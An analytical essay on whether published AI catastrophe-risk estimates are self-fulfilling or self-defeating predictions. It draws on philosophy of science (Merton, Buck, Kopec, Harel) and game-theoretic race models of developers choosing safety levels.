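# How published AI risk estimates change what developers and governments do

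## Predictions that change what they predict

AI researchers, professional forecasters and AI company staff publish estimates of how likely advanced AI is to cause serious harm. Their readers include developers and legislators whose decisions affect that likelihood, so publishing an estimate can change the probability it describes. Philosophers call a prediction *reflexive* when publishing it has this effect. The idea is much older than AI, and the standard examples concern banks, wheat and elections.

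On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI models. He thought that Anthropic and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly, as PBS reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and he accused them of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quoted Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade. He added that the danger did not come from present models.

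By the next day, Coxon's post had drawn more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Two days later, Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reported that a growing number of members of Congress were calling for regulation after the two posts. On 29 September, Representative Ro Khanna cited "civilizational extinction risk" and put forward a bill that would temporarily ban recursive AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

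Politicians changed what they said and proposed, but this does not establish that the risk itself rose or fell. A definition of reflexive prediction has to distinguish a change in what politicians say and propose from a change in the risk.

Risk estimates come from several kinds of publisher. Academic groups survey AI researchers and report the spread of their answers. Forecasters put probabilities and dates on events, sometimes in tournaments that score them for accuracy. Company staff give personal estimates, as Hubinger did, and some developers issue formal risk reports on their own models. Axios collected some of the best-known personal estimates. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has given a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The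 readers who can act on these estimates are executives deciding whether to train or release a model, legislators, investors, and researchers deciding where to work.

### Estimates, forecasts and warnings

A *risk estimate* states a probability or range of probabilities that AI causes a given harm by a given date or under given conditions. Hubinger's estimate includes all of these. Amodei's 25%, as Axios reports it, specifies neither a date nor a definite harm, so the two can't be compared directly. Even a complete estimate can rest on personal judgment. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that Hubinger was giving a personal view, not a company forecast, and that subjective probabilities about unprecedented events are not measurements.

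A *forecast* is any statement about what will happen or how likely it is, whether the event is good, bad or neither. Risk estimates are one kind of forecast, but a prediction of the year in which AI will write most of the world's software is a forecast and not a risk estimate. A *warning* is a public statement that a danger is serious, with or without a number. Coxon's post was a warning, and Hubinger's reply was both a warning and a risk estimate.

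The same statement can serve several of these purposes. Ortmann, in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, gives the example of an epidemiologist who states that a disease's reproduction number is above 1. Depending on the setting, this may be a warning to policymakers, a claim submitted for peer review, or reassurance to colleagues that a model works. The meaning of an AI risk estimate can similarly change when it leaves the lab. According to Axios, people inside a lab can use a 10% figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside increasingly hear it as a safety alarm.

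A text can also influence people without predicting anything. In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a story in which AI agents have replaced office workers and consumer spending has collapsed. The firm labelled it "a scenario, not a prediction". The next day the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by over 800 points. DePorre (2026), in *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down*, named the story as the main reason. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said only that it may have been part of the cause. That seems the safer reading, since this was a single day's fall and investors were already nervous.

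### The bank run and the wheat glut

The sociologist Robert Merton supplied the standard example. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagines a flourishing bank in 1932. One Wednesday its president notices two dozen men from the local steel plant and mattress factory queuing at the counters, although their payday is Saturday. A rumour has gone round that the bank is insolvent. The rumour is false: the bank's assets cover its debts. But no bank keeps all its depositors' money in cash, and this one cannot repay everybody in the same week. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, sets out the logic as a sequence, which runs roughly like this:

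1. One depositor believes that the bank is insolvent and withdraws her money.
2. A second depositor, seeing the withdrawal, comes to believe the same and withdraws his.
3. The two withdrawals persuade a third, and each new withdrawal makes the next more likely.
4. The withdrawals together exhaust the bank, and it fails.

Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that prompts behaviour that makes the belief true. He contrasts this with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. He adds that whoever spread the false belief will cite the outcome as proof of having been right all along.

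Biggs makes two revisions. First, because it is often hard to say what the "true" state was before anyone acted, he requires only that the belief be false or arbitrary, in the sense that a different belief would have produced a different outcome. Second, he requires that at least some of the people involved misread the cause, as the depositors do when they conclude from the failure that the bank was unsound from the start. This second condition excludes driving on the left in Britain, where people do it because everyone else does and know that this is the reason. It would also exclude a company that speeds up its AI work knowing that its own haste makes its rivals hurry. That seems too narrow for the study of AI risk, because the rivals hurry whether or not the company understands its effect on them.

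Merton mentioned the opposite effect only in a footnote, where he called it "suicidal prophecy". *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) quotes the usual example, which comes from the philosopher Roger Buck. An agricultural economist predicts a wheat glut and a sharp fall in the price. So many growers believe him and use their land for something else that the glut never comes, and the price may even rise.

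Harel gives another example that is more like an AI warning. Some decades ago, many scientists expected the snow leopard to die out soon. Governments and conservation groups acted on the prediction, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared that the species was no longer endangered. Harel treats this as a clear case of a self-defeating prediction. That claim probably needs more support, since a species can also leave the endangered list because of a better count. To support it, Harel would need to estimate how many leopards there would have been without the warnings.

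### A definition in probabilities

Let E be the predicted event. The effect of publishing the prediction is then

P(E if published) − P(E if not published).

If the difference is positive, the prediction is self-fulfilling. If it is negative, the prediction is self-defeating. If it is zero, the prediction is not reflexive at all. Some invented numbers:

| Predicted event E | P(E if not published) | P(E if published) | Difference |
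|---|---|---|---|
| The bank fails | 2% | 90% | +88 points |
| Wheat glut | 70% | 20% | −50 points |
| AI catastrophe; readers add safeguards | 10% | 7% | −3 points |
| AI catastrophe; readers hurry to be first | 10% | 12% | +2 points |

The sign describes what happens to the event, and it is easy to confuse this with what happens to the accuracy of the stated number. Suppose that a forecaster publishes a risk of 10% when the risk, left alone, would have been 20%. Alarmed developers take precautions and bring it down to 10%. The estimate is self-defeating by the definition, because publication made the catastrophe less likely, and yet the published figure has become exactly right. (Finding a figure that is still right after people have reacted to it is a separate problem.)

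"If not published" also needs a definite meaning. Michelson (2023) remarks in *Reflexive Measurement* that a bank run announced on the front page of a national newspaper has a vastly different effect from one announced in a student paper, so the comparison has to specify who publishes, where, and to whom. Axios notes that influential figures had voiced extinction estimates similar to Hubinger's for years, so the alternative to his post is a world in which those estimates exist and Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, keeps quiet.

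### How the definition developed

Buck wrote in 1963, when philosophers of science had just begun to take the subject up. Harel lists his four conditions for a reflexive prediction:

- The prediction would have had a different truth value if its publication status had been different.
- That status was causally necessary for people to hold the beliefs that mattered.
- People believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so had they heard it.
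- Something about the publication or its consequences was abnormal, or at least unexpected by somebody relevant.

The middle two conditions make belief and action central, and most later writers interested in mechanism have kept them. The last, odder condition rests on a distinction between normal and abnormal conditions, which Grünbaum (1963) praised as perceptive and sound in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*. But this distinction causes a problem when applied to AI. A safety warning is supposed to change behaviour, and if it works just as its author and everyone else expected, it arguably stops counting as reflexive.

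In 1973, George Romanos dropped the reference to belief and defined a prediction as reflexive if the way someone formulates and disseminates it helps cause it to come true or false. This became the accepted definition. Philosophers of science then more or less abandoned the topic for decades, according to *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe, 2018).

Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, argues that the accepted definition of reflexive predictions had made them vanishingly rare. He reads Romanos as requiring that publication be *sufficient* to produce the outcome, and uses an election to show what this excludes. Smith leads Jones by nine among voters who have decided, and ten others will each toss a coin. If an analyst keeps quiet, Jones wins only if all ten coins favor him, a chance of 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. If she predicts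 a Jones victory on television, 18 people who had not meant to vote turn out for him. Smith then needs all ten coins, so Jones's chance rises to about 99.9%. But since Smith could still win, publication was not sufficient for a Jones victory, and the strict definition does not count the prediction as self-fulfilling.

Kopec therefore calls a prediction *strongly reflexive* if publishing it is sufficient to flip its truth value, and *weakly reflexive* if publishing it changes the probability of the event. The formula above describes weak reflexivity, which comes in degrees and covers every case where chance plays some part, which includes nearly everything in human affairs.

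Kopec notes on his last page that "there is a 90% chance X will win" is strictly a statement about present chances, not a prediction, and he leaves such statements for later work. Most AI risk estimates have this form. Measuring the change in P(E) still works for them, because it requires only an event and two situations to compare, but they can't simply be said to "come true".

Lowe makes a different objection, that probabilities can hide a large effect. In experiments from 1981, people could contribute to a common fund or keep their money. A strong version of economic theory predicted that they would give nothing. Most groups gave between 40% and 60% on average, and economics graduate students gave about 20%. (The economists may have learned selfishness from the theory, or selfish people may choose economics; there is evidence for both.) Lowe then imagines telling only some of the participants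 about the prediction, and supposes that those who hear it give 20% while the rest give 50%. Kopec's measure would show almost no effect despite this large change in behaviour, because the predicted event, a total of exactly zero, is extremely unlikely with or without the prediction. Anyone measuring the effect of an AI risk estimate should therefore choose E carefully. A warning might halve the expected number of deaths from AI-assisted attacks while hardly changing the probability of extinction, and someone who looked only at extinction would conclude that the warning had done nothing.

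Harel rejects both lines of definition as inadequate for his purpose, though he says they are not wrong. He is concerned with how people react to a belief, and the Romanos version includes cases with no such reaction. For example, a scientist predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear. Editors find the prediction amusing and run stories on it, which bring the total to the predicted number. Publishing the prediction makes it true, but no editor believes it or even considers whether it is correct.

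Harel also distrusts comparing a published prediction with an unpublished one, because nobody can observe what would have happened without publication. He instead compares a theory's predictions over time. He calls a theory self-defeating when its predictions of some quantity were true in an earlier period and false in a later one, people in the later period believed the prediction and acted as they did because of that belief, and their actions were sufficient to make it false. For example, an economist whose wheat forecasts were right until growers began to trust them would have the evidence Harel asks for.

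This definition suits events that happen repeatedly, but it is much less useful for the estimates that prompted the alarm of September 2026. Human extinction has no earlier period in which forecasts of it came true, so Harel's first condition cannot be applied. His definition also still depends on a counterfactual, because calling the reaction "sufficient" is a causal claim. Comparing two periods cannot establish that claim alone, since the weather may also have changed between them. For one-off catastrophes, the comparison of P(E) with and without publication remains the right definition, even though anyone applying it has to estimate one of the two probabilities.

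Buck limited reflexivity to "social actors", but Harel extends it to any agent that can act on a belief, including, in principle, an advanced AI system. A separate worry is that AI models absorb forecasts about AI from their training text and come to behave accordingly. That worry concerns what a model learns, not what people decide after reading a forecast.

### Weak, strong and vicious self-defeat

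Harel sorts self-defeating cases by two questions: could anyone have predicted the reaction, and were people trying to prove the prediction wrong? (His "weak" and "strong" have nothing to do with Kopec's.)

Self-defeat is *weak* when the reaction is predictable and nobody is trying to make the forecast wrong. The wheat growers only want a good price. A forecaster who knows how they respond may be able to adjust the forecast to account for it, although Harel argues that in many cases no published number will be correct. The equivalent in AI would be a developer whose usual procedure is to add safeguards when an outside estimate exceeds some level.

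In *strong* self-defeat, people react to a prediction in a way nobody could foresee, typically by inventing something, though again nobody is trying to embarrass the forecaster. In Harel's example, a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads this and builds a technology that can. Since the forecast could not have accounted for this reaction, Harel concludes that a correct public prediction is impossible here. He concedes that creativity would also spoil unpublished predictions, but argues that a frightening prediction can prompt inventions that would otherwise have been very unlikely. People who publish warnings about unsolved alignment problems hope for roughly this effect.

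*Vicious* self-defeat occurs when people set out to make the prediction fail. Harel describes it as a two-move game. The scientist announces a value, and the other player, who controls the outcome and wins only if the scientist is wrong, picks a different one, so the scientist cannot win. In Harel's example, growers who want a higher official wheat price plant less than the government economist forecast, accept a worse year, and then point to the shortage as evidence that the economist set the price too low. Harel suspects that some firms under price controls do this but admits that it would be hard to prove, since they would hide it. A developer that wanted to discredit a particular forecaster would have the same motive, at least for predictions it could easily falsify, such as the date of its next release.

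### Three hard cases

Suppose a think tank publishes an estimate of a 30% risk of an AI-caused pandemic and nobody pays attention. Publication doesn't change the probability of the pandemic, so the forecast is not reflexive. Buck and Harel agree, because nobody believed it. Michelson and Harel disagree about cases where people react to the fact of publication without believing the forecast's content. Michelson imagines the chairman of the US Federal Reserve reading out the annual economic forecast on television in ancient Sumerian. No viewer learns what the forecast is, but investors might well lose confidence in the institution. Michelson counts this as reflexivity, but Harel cannot, because nobody formed a belief about the forecast.

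Hubinger's post raised the same difficulty in a milder form. Axios reports that many people saw it as a communications blunder or as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share sale. A senator who thinks the 10% figure is nonsense may still decide that a company whose staff talk this way needs a regulator. The probability definition counts that response if it changes the risk. It works better here than Harel's definition because the effect on the risk doesn't depend on whether the senator believed the number.

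A warning can also change a good deal of conduct without changing the risk. Ortmann calls a statement "generically" performative if it has any effects at all, and "reflexively" performative only if those effects bear on its own accuracy. Sometimes the conduct doesn't affect the risk, as when a frightened reader sells shares or stops using a chatbot. Sometimes the effects cancel out. If a warning leads one developer to slow down, lowering the risk by two percentage points, and a rival uses the opening to speed up, raising it by two, the risk is unchanged even though both companies changed their plans. Michelson makes the same observation about elections, where a published poll can switch many individual votes and leave the result unchanged. The response in Congress should be assumed to have left the risk unchanged until someone shows otherwise, because calls for new rules and a proposed bill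 affect P(E) only if they alter what developers build or how carefully they build it.

In the remaining case, the forecast comes true for unrelated reasons. Suppose Merton's bank was in fact insolvent and examiners were going to close it on Friday. The rumour starts on Wednesday, and the run closes the bank a day early. Kopec uses this kind of overdetermination against Romanos, arguing that the run was sufficient to ruin the bank, but the rumour did not fulfil itself because the bank would have failed that week anyway. The probability of failure by the end of the week was 100% with or without the rumour.

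When neither probability is 100%, a self-fulfilling forecast may not have caused the event it predicted. Suppose publishing a forecast of a serious AI accident raises the probability of one from 10% to 15%, because a few companies cut their testing to get ahead. The accident then happens at a company that never heard of the forecast. The forecast was self-fulfilling in Kopec's sense because it raised the chance of what it predicted, but it had no part in the accident that occurred.

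## How an estimate changes a decision

A published estimate changes the risk only by changing what somebody decides: how long to test a model before release, whether to found a company, how to vote on a bill. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that scenarios of AI catastrophe usually leave this step out. People respond to their own interpretation of what is coming, and two readers of one estimate can interpret it quite differently. At least five conclusions are possible:

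| The reader concludes that | and so may | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| the danger is large | add safeguards, test for longer, regulate | lowers it |
| the technology is powerful | start or fund a project | usually raises it |
| a rival will get there first | speed up and drop safety work | usually raises it |
| others are worried enough to cooperate | offer to slow down if they do | lowers it, if they do |
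| disaster will come whatever anyone does | give up on safety | raises it |

Most people who publish risk estimates hope to prompt precautions, and theory gives some support for expecting them. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states racing to build a dangerous technology and prove that expected safety rises or stays the same as the average damage from a disaster increases. The result is about how bad a disaster would be, but a reader who learns that one is more likely has much the same reason to be careful.

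An AI capable of killing everyone could presumably do many other things, some of them very profitable, which makes some risk estimates information hazards. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines these as risks that arise from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Two of Bostrom's subtypes, listed on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Types of information hazards*, fit AI warnings fairly well. In an *idea hazard*, a general idea creates risk even without technical details. In an *attention hazard*, drawing attention to already known information causes the harm. Whether early warnings drew people into founding OpenAI and its rivals is a historical question.

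An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information, so a badly mistaken forecast that sets off a race is not an information hazard, even though it does harm.

Fear of falling behind a rival has long influenced weapons research. Einstein, whose letter to President Roosevelt had urged work on an atomic bomb, later said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. In 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the estimate was wrong and the Soviet Union had only 4. It still built more than 1,000 by 1965, so fear of being behind can't be the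 whole explanation.

A developer can also learn about its rivals from their risk estimates. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange. A rival's public alarm makes it more believable that the rival would slow down, but doesn't ensure that it will.

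### Fatalism

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei made the best-known recent version of the argument that expecting disaster leads people to give up. He urged readers to avoid "doomerism" and added in parentheses that belief in inevitable doom is "both a false and self-fulfilling belief".

A belief about risk can be self-fulfilling and still wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that safety research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 20%. A researcher who thinks the chance is 99% with or without her work has no reason to do it. If everyone thinks as she does, nobody does the research and the chance stays at 40%. Their belief has doubled the risk, but the risk is still far below 99%.

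A reader's belief that effort makes no difference discourages action much more than a high estimate does. If a treaty would cut the risk from 90% to 30%, that is an excellent reason to work on the treaty, whereas a 5% risk that nothing can alter is no reason to do anything. But a very high figure published alone encourages fatalism, because readers have to guess how much of the risk they could change.

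Amodei doesn't show that many people have given up, and as the head of a company that builds these systems, he has an interest in readers rejecting the idea that building them must end badly. He gives more detail about another way warnings can fail. In his account, some of the least sensible people became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and they demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. This provoked a backlash, and by 2025 and 2026 the opportunities of AI, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions. If he is right, a warning can raise the risk even through its effect on people who never believed it, by making the whole subject look disreputable.

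### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of developers who fear that a rival will win. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
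3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s. With probability 1 − s it causes a disaster that hits everybody.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. Here e is the *enmity* between teams, or how much each minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill decides the race, because dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score.

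Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. One example has two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 1.5.

Suppose first that neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. This could happen because a team may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s, so the expected gain is esε/µ. But in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/2. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(2e) = 0.75. Both teams choose this level, so the risk of disaster is 25%.

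If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's, the equilibrium safety level is s = x/2. A team with capability 0.3 chooses a safety of 0.15, and the strongest possible team, at 1.5, chooses 0.75. The winner's capability averages 1.0, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk is 50%.

Finally, suppose both teams know both capabilities, and call the gap between them Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by choosing a safety just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s from losing. These payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, where the leader is secure. With capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9, the leader therefore chooses a safety of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. With capabilities of 1.4 and 0.2, it can choose complete safety and still be secure. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 51.9%.

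The general formulas are:

| Each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) |
| its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] |
| every capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

If µ is at least en, the risk in the top row is zero. If µ is at least en − e + 1, the risk in the middle row becomes (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ]. The last term in the bottom row applies only when µ is at least e. Putting in some other values gives:

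| Teams | Enmity e | µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 51.9% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 77.8% | 66.7% |

### Why knowing more can be worse

Risk is lowest in every row when teams have no information. The jump from 25% to 50% in the top row happens because teams that know they are weak cut their precautions. A team with capability 0.3 will win only if its rival is weaker still, a 20% chance, so extra danger in its own project does it little expected harm, and cutting precautions makes up for some of its disadvantage. With no information, the teams' scores are spread over a range of 1.5 points. With private information the range is only 0.75, so every team has closer competition and cutting corners improves its chance of winning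 by more. Strong teams have to respond by cutting corners too.

When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. Armstrong and colleagues explain why public information is more dangerous than private information when skill matters a great deal, as in the row with µ = 10. Under private information, a reckless team can win only if both teams turn out weak, and the probability of that falls as 1/µ². Under public information, the teams only need to be close in capability, and the probability of that falls more slowly, as 1/µ. With lower enmity, private information can be the more dangerous of the two, as two of the rows show.

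It would be easy to conclude from this that publishing risk estimates is dangerous. The model doesn't support that. The information in it concerns who is capable of what, and a bare 10% chance of extinction contains none of that. Benchmark results do, and so does a forecast that two named companies are neck and neck. (AI 2027, a scenario from 2025 about an American and a Chinese AI project, combined a warning with a picture of this kind.)

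### Adding belief in the danger

The teams in the 2013 model would learn nothing from a risk estimate, because they already know that a project with safety s ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. The model also has no regulators. Armstrong and colleagues mention that agreements could move teams away from the equilibrium, but the teams in the model can't make any. They also choose only once, so none can slow down and see whether its rival follows.

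Doubt is easy to add, at least in the case with no information. Let p be the probability that the teams give to the danger being real, so that they expect a disaster with probability p(1 − s) while the true probability remains 1 − s. Winning instead of losing now seems to be worth e[1 − p(1 − s)], and a small cut in safety seems to cost only p/n as much as the size of the cut. Balancing the two as before gives

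s = 1 − 1/p + µ/(en),

or zero if this is negative. (At p = 1 it is the original formula.) Safety rises with p, so more belief in the danger means more precautions, provided that nothing else changes.

Something else probably will change. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that if the American and Chinese governments both came to take the safety risk seriously, they would also realise that economic and military predominance was at stake. In the model, this means that the evidence that raises p also raises e. Here is the true risk with two teams and µ = 1.5:

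| | Enmity stays at 0.75 | Enmity rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief stays at 80% | 25% | 50% |
| Belief rises to 100% | 0% | 25% |

Suppose the teams start in the top left corner and someone publishes a convincing estimate. If they learn only about the danger, the risk disappears. If they learn only about the prize, the risk doubles. If they learn about both, the risk ends up where it began, even though their beliefs about both have changed. The same text could lead to all three results, so nobody can work out its net effect without knowing what its readers already believed and what they want.

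The number of teams convinced also matters. With e = 1, if two teams both think disaster is impossible (p = 0), neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain. If one team becomes completely convinced of the danger and knows its rival is still a sceptic, its best choice is a safety of 0.5, less than the 0.75 it would choose against an equally worried rival. It then wins only 22% of the time, and the risk falls from 100% to 89%. If the other team is convinced as well, the risk falls to 25%. Most of the reduction comes from convincing the second team. This seems to me the strongest argument in the model for publishing an estimate openly instead of sending it to one sympathetic company.

 

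A fatalist team behaves just like the sceptical one. It thinks disaster has a fixed probability whatever level of safety it picks, so precautions would only reduce its chance of winning, and it takes none.

### When worry makes cooperation possible

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. A LessWrong user argues that enough danger turns it into a different game, in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), by Ikaxas. Let winning be worth W, losing −W, a catastrophe −D, and no race at all zero, and let q be the chance that whoever builds the AI loses control of it. If the other side has paused, building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD. This is worse than pausing too whenever

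q > W/(W + D).

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. Above the threshold, the game is a *stag hunt*, in which each side wants to pause if the other pauses and build if the other builds. An estimate that moves both sides above the threshold therefore makes a stable agreement possible, but each side still needs assurance that the other will comply.

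The weak point is the ratio of D to W. A commenter on the post noted that a leader may see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which makes W enormous. If readers conclude from an estimate that W is three times as large as they had thought, a ratio of 9 falls to 3 and the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. Readers who believed the risk was 15% would then have reason to break a pause they previously had reason to honour.

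Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, is in nobody's self-interest. Their reasons are that racing adds to catastrophic risk, winning may not bring decisive power over the losers, and cooperation is available instead. But a single company can't choose cooperation alone. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them, so convincing them of this would not stop them. Commitment devices and regulation of resources can help in some versions of their model. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares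 other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer.

### What later models say about information

Emery-Xu and colleagues generalise the 2013 model by adding luck. In the original, the highest score always wins. In theirs, a team with score k₁ beats a team with score k₂ with probability

e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718…, not enmity, and m measures how *decisive* the race is. A lead of 0.3 points gives a 57% chance of winning when m = 1 and a 95% chance when m = 10. As m grows without limit, the 2013 model returns.

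They agree with Armstrong and colleagues that teams are at least as safe knowing nothing as knowing only their own capability. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they find public information safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, with enmity at 0.9, private information becomes the safer of the two once decisiveness (m) passes 6. Public information leads teams to compete less when they discover they are far apart, but to cut corners when they discover they are close. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners does little to help a team win even a close race, so the first effect is larger.

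The paper's historical cases fit this pattern. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it was in a close race, and it launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons secret and did not set off a race. But these few cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence that it is right.

Decisiveness is the part that bears most directly on AI forecasts. Early in the Second World War, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb could be built soon, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project was using 0.4% of American GDP. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that confidence in rapid progress made the race look more decisive and so more dangerous, and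 they warn that unfounded hype could have the same effect with other technologies. A forecast that powerful AI is close and that the path to it is clear could therefore raise the risk even if it included nothing about who was ahead.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the idea that weak competitors are the reckless ones. But in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

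The results change again if developers can watch each other and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let two firms adjust their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate g, where 1 is the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research. If the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting mutual restraint is not. If it is intermediate, racing and *pacing* are both equilibria, where pacing means holding capabilities back so that safety research can keep up. If it is high, only pacing is an equilibrium.

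They also give a condition for pacing together to pay better than racing together. If both firms' profits grow at a rate G when both race, and safety research moves at a fraction g of the top speed, the effective hazard has to exceed (1 − g)G. With profits growing 20% a year and safety research moving at half the top speed, the threshold is 10% a year. Firms may keep racing even when the hazard is above this threshold, because in the intermediate zone each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In that zone, an estimate may do more to slow a firm by persuading it that its rival is frightened than by persuading it that the hazard is higher.

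Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model, since a firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. This is nearly the opposite of the 2013 result because the firms here choose repeatedly. Seeing a close rival can only frighten teams that choose once, but repeated choices also let them reward a rival's restraint. Real developers choose repeatedly, so the later model seems the better guide on this point, though it has only two firms.

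*Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh published two months earlier, has firms that can stop but never restart. In its basic version stopping ends the danger, and a higher hazard shortens the race. The result can reverse if the danger persists after development stops. A firm then stops only when the proportional gain in profit from further progress is no more than

(growth of the hazard) / (discount rate + level of the hazard).

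If the discount rate and the hazard are both 5% and the next step would add one percentage point to the hazard, the right-hand side is 0.01/0.10, or 10%, so a firm that expects a 7% gain stops. If the hazard is 15% instead and the next step still adds one point, the right-hand side is 0.01/0.20, or 5%, so the same firm continues. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, because a firm that will probably not survive anyway has little future profit to protect. It resembles fatalism, except that everyone in the model is right about the risk and about what stopping would achieve.

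When firms don't trust each other, learning sooner that a rival has stopped can keep them from stopping themselves. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be facing a "crazy" rival that will never stop. In one of their examples, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If one unit of time in the model is a year, and firms take more than about 2.3 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms all stop immediately. If the average delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Below about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a firm can expect a rational rival to notice soon and follow.

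## Whether AI-risk warnings led to the founding of rival labs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wished OpenAI did not exist, has argued since the early 2000s that superhuman AI will probably kill everyone unless its builders first solve some very hard problems. On 3 February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", in a post that Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reprinted. He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and was "critical in the decision to start openai".

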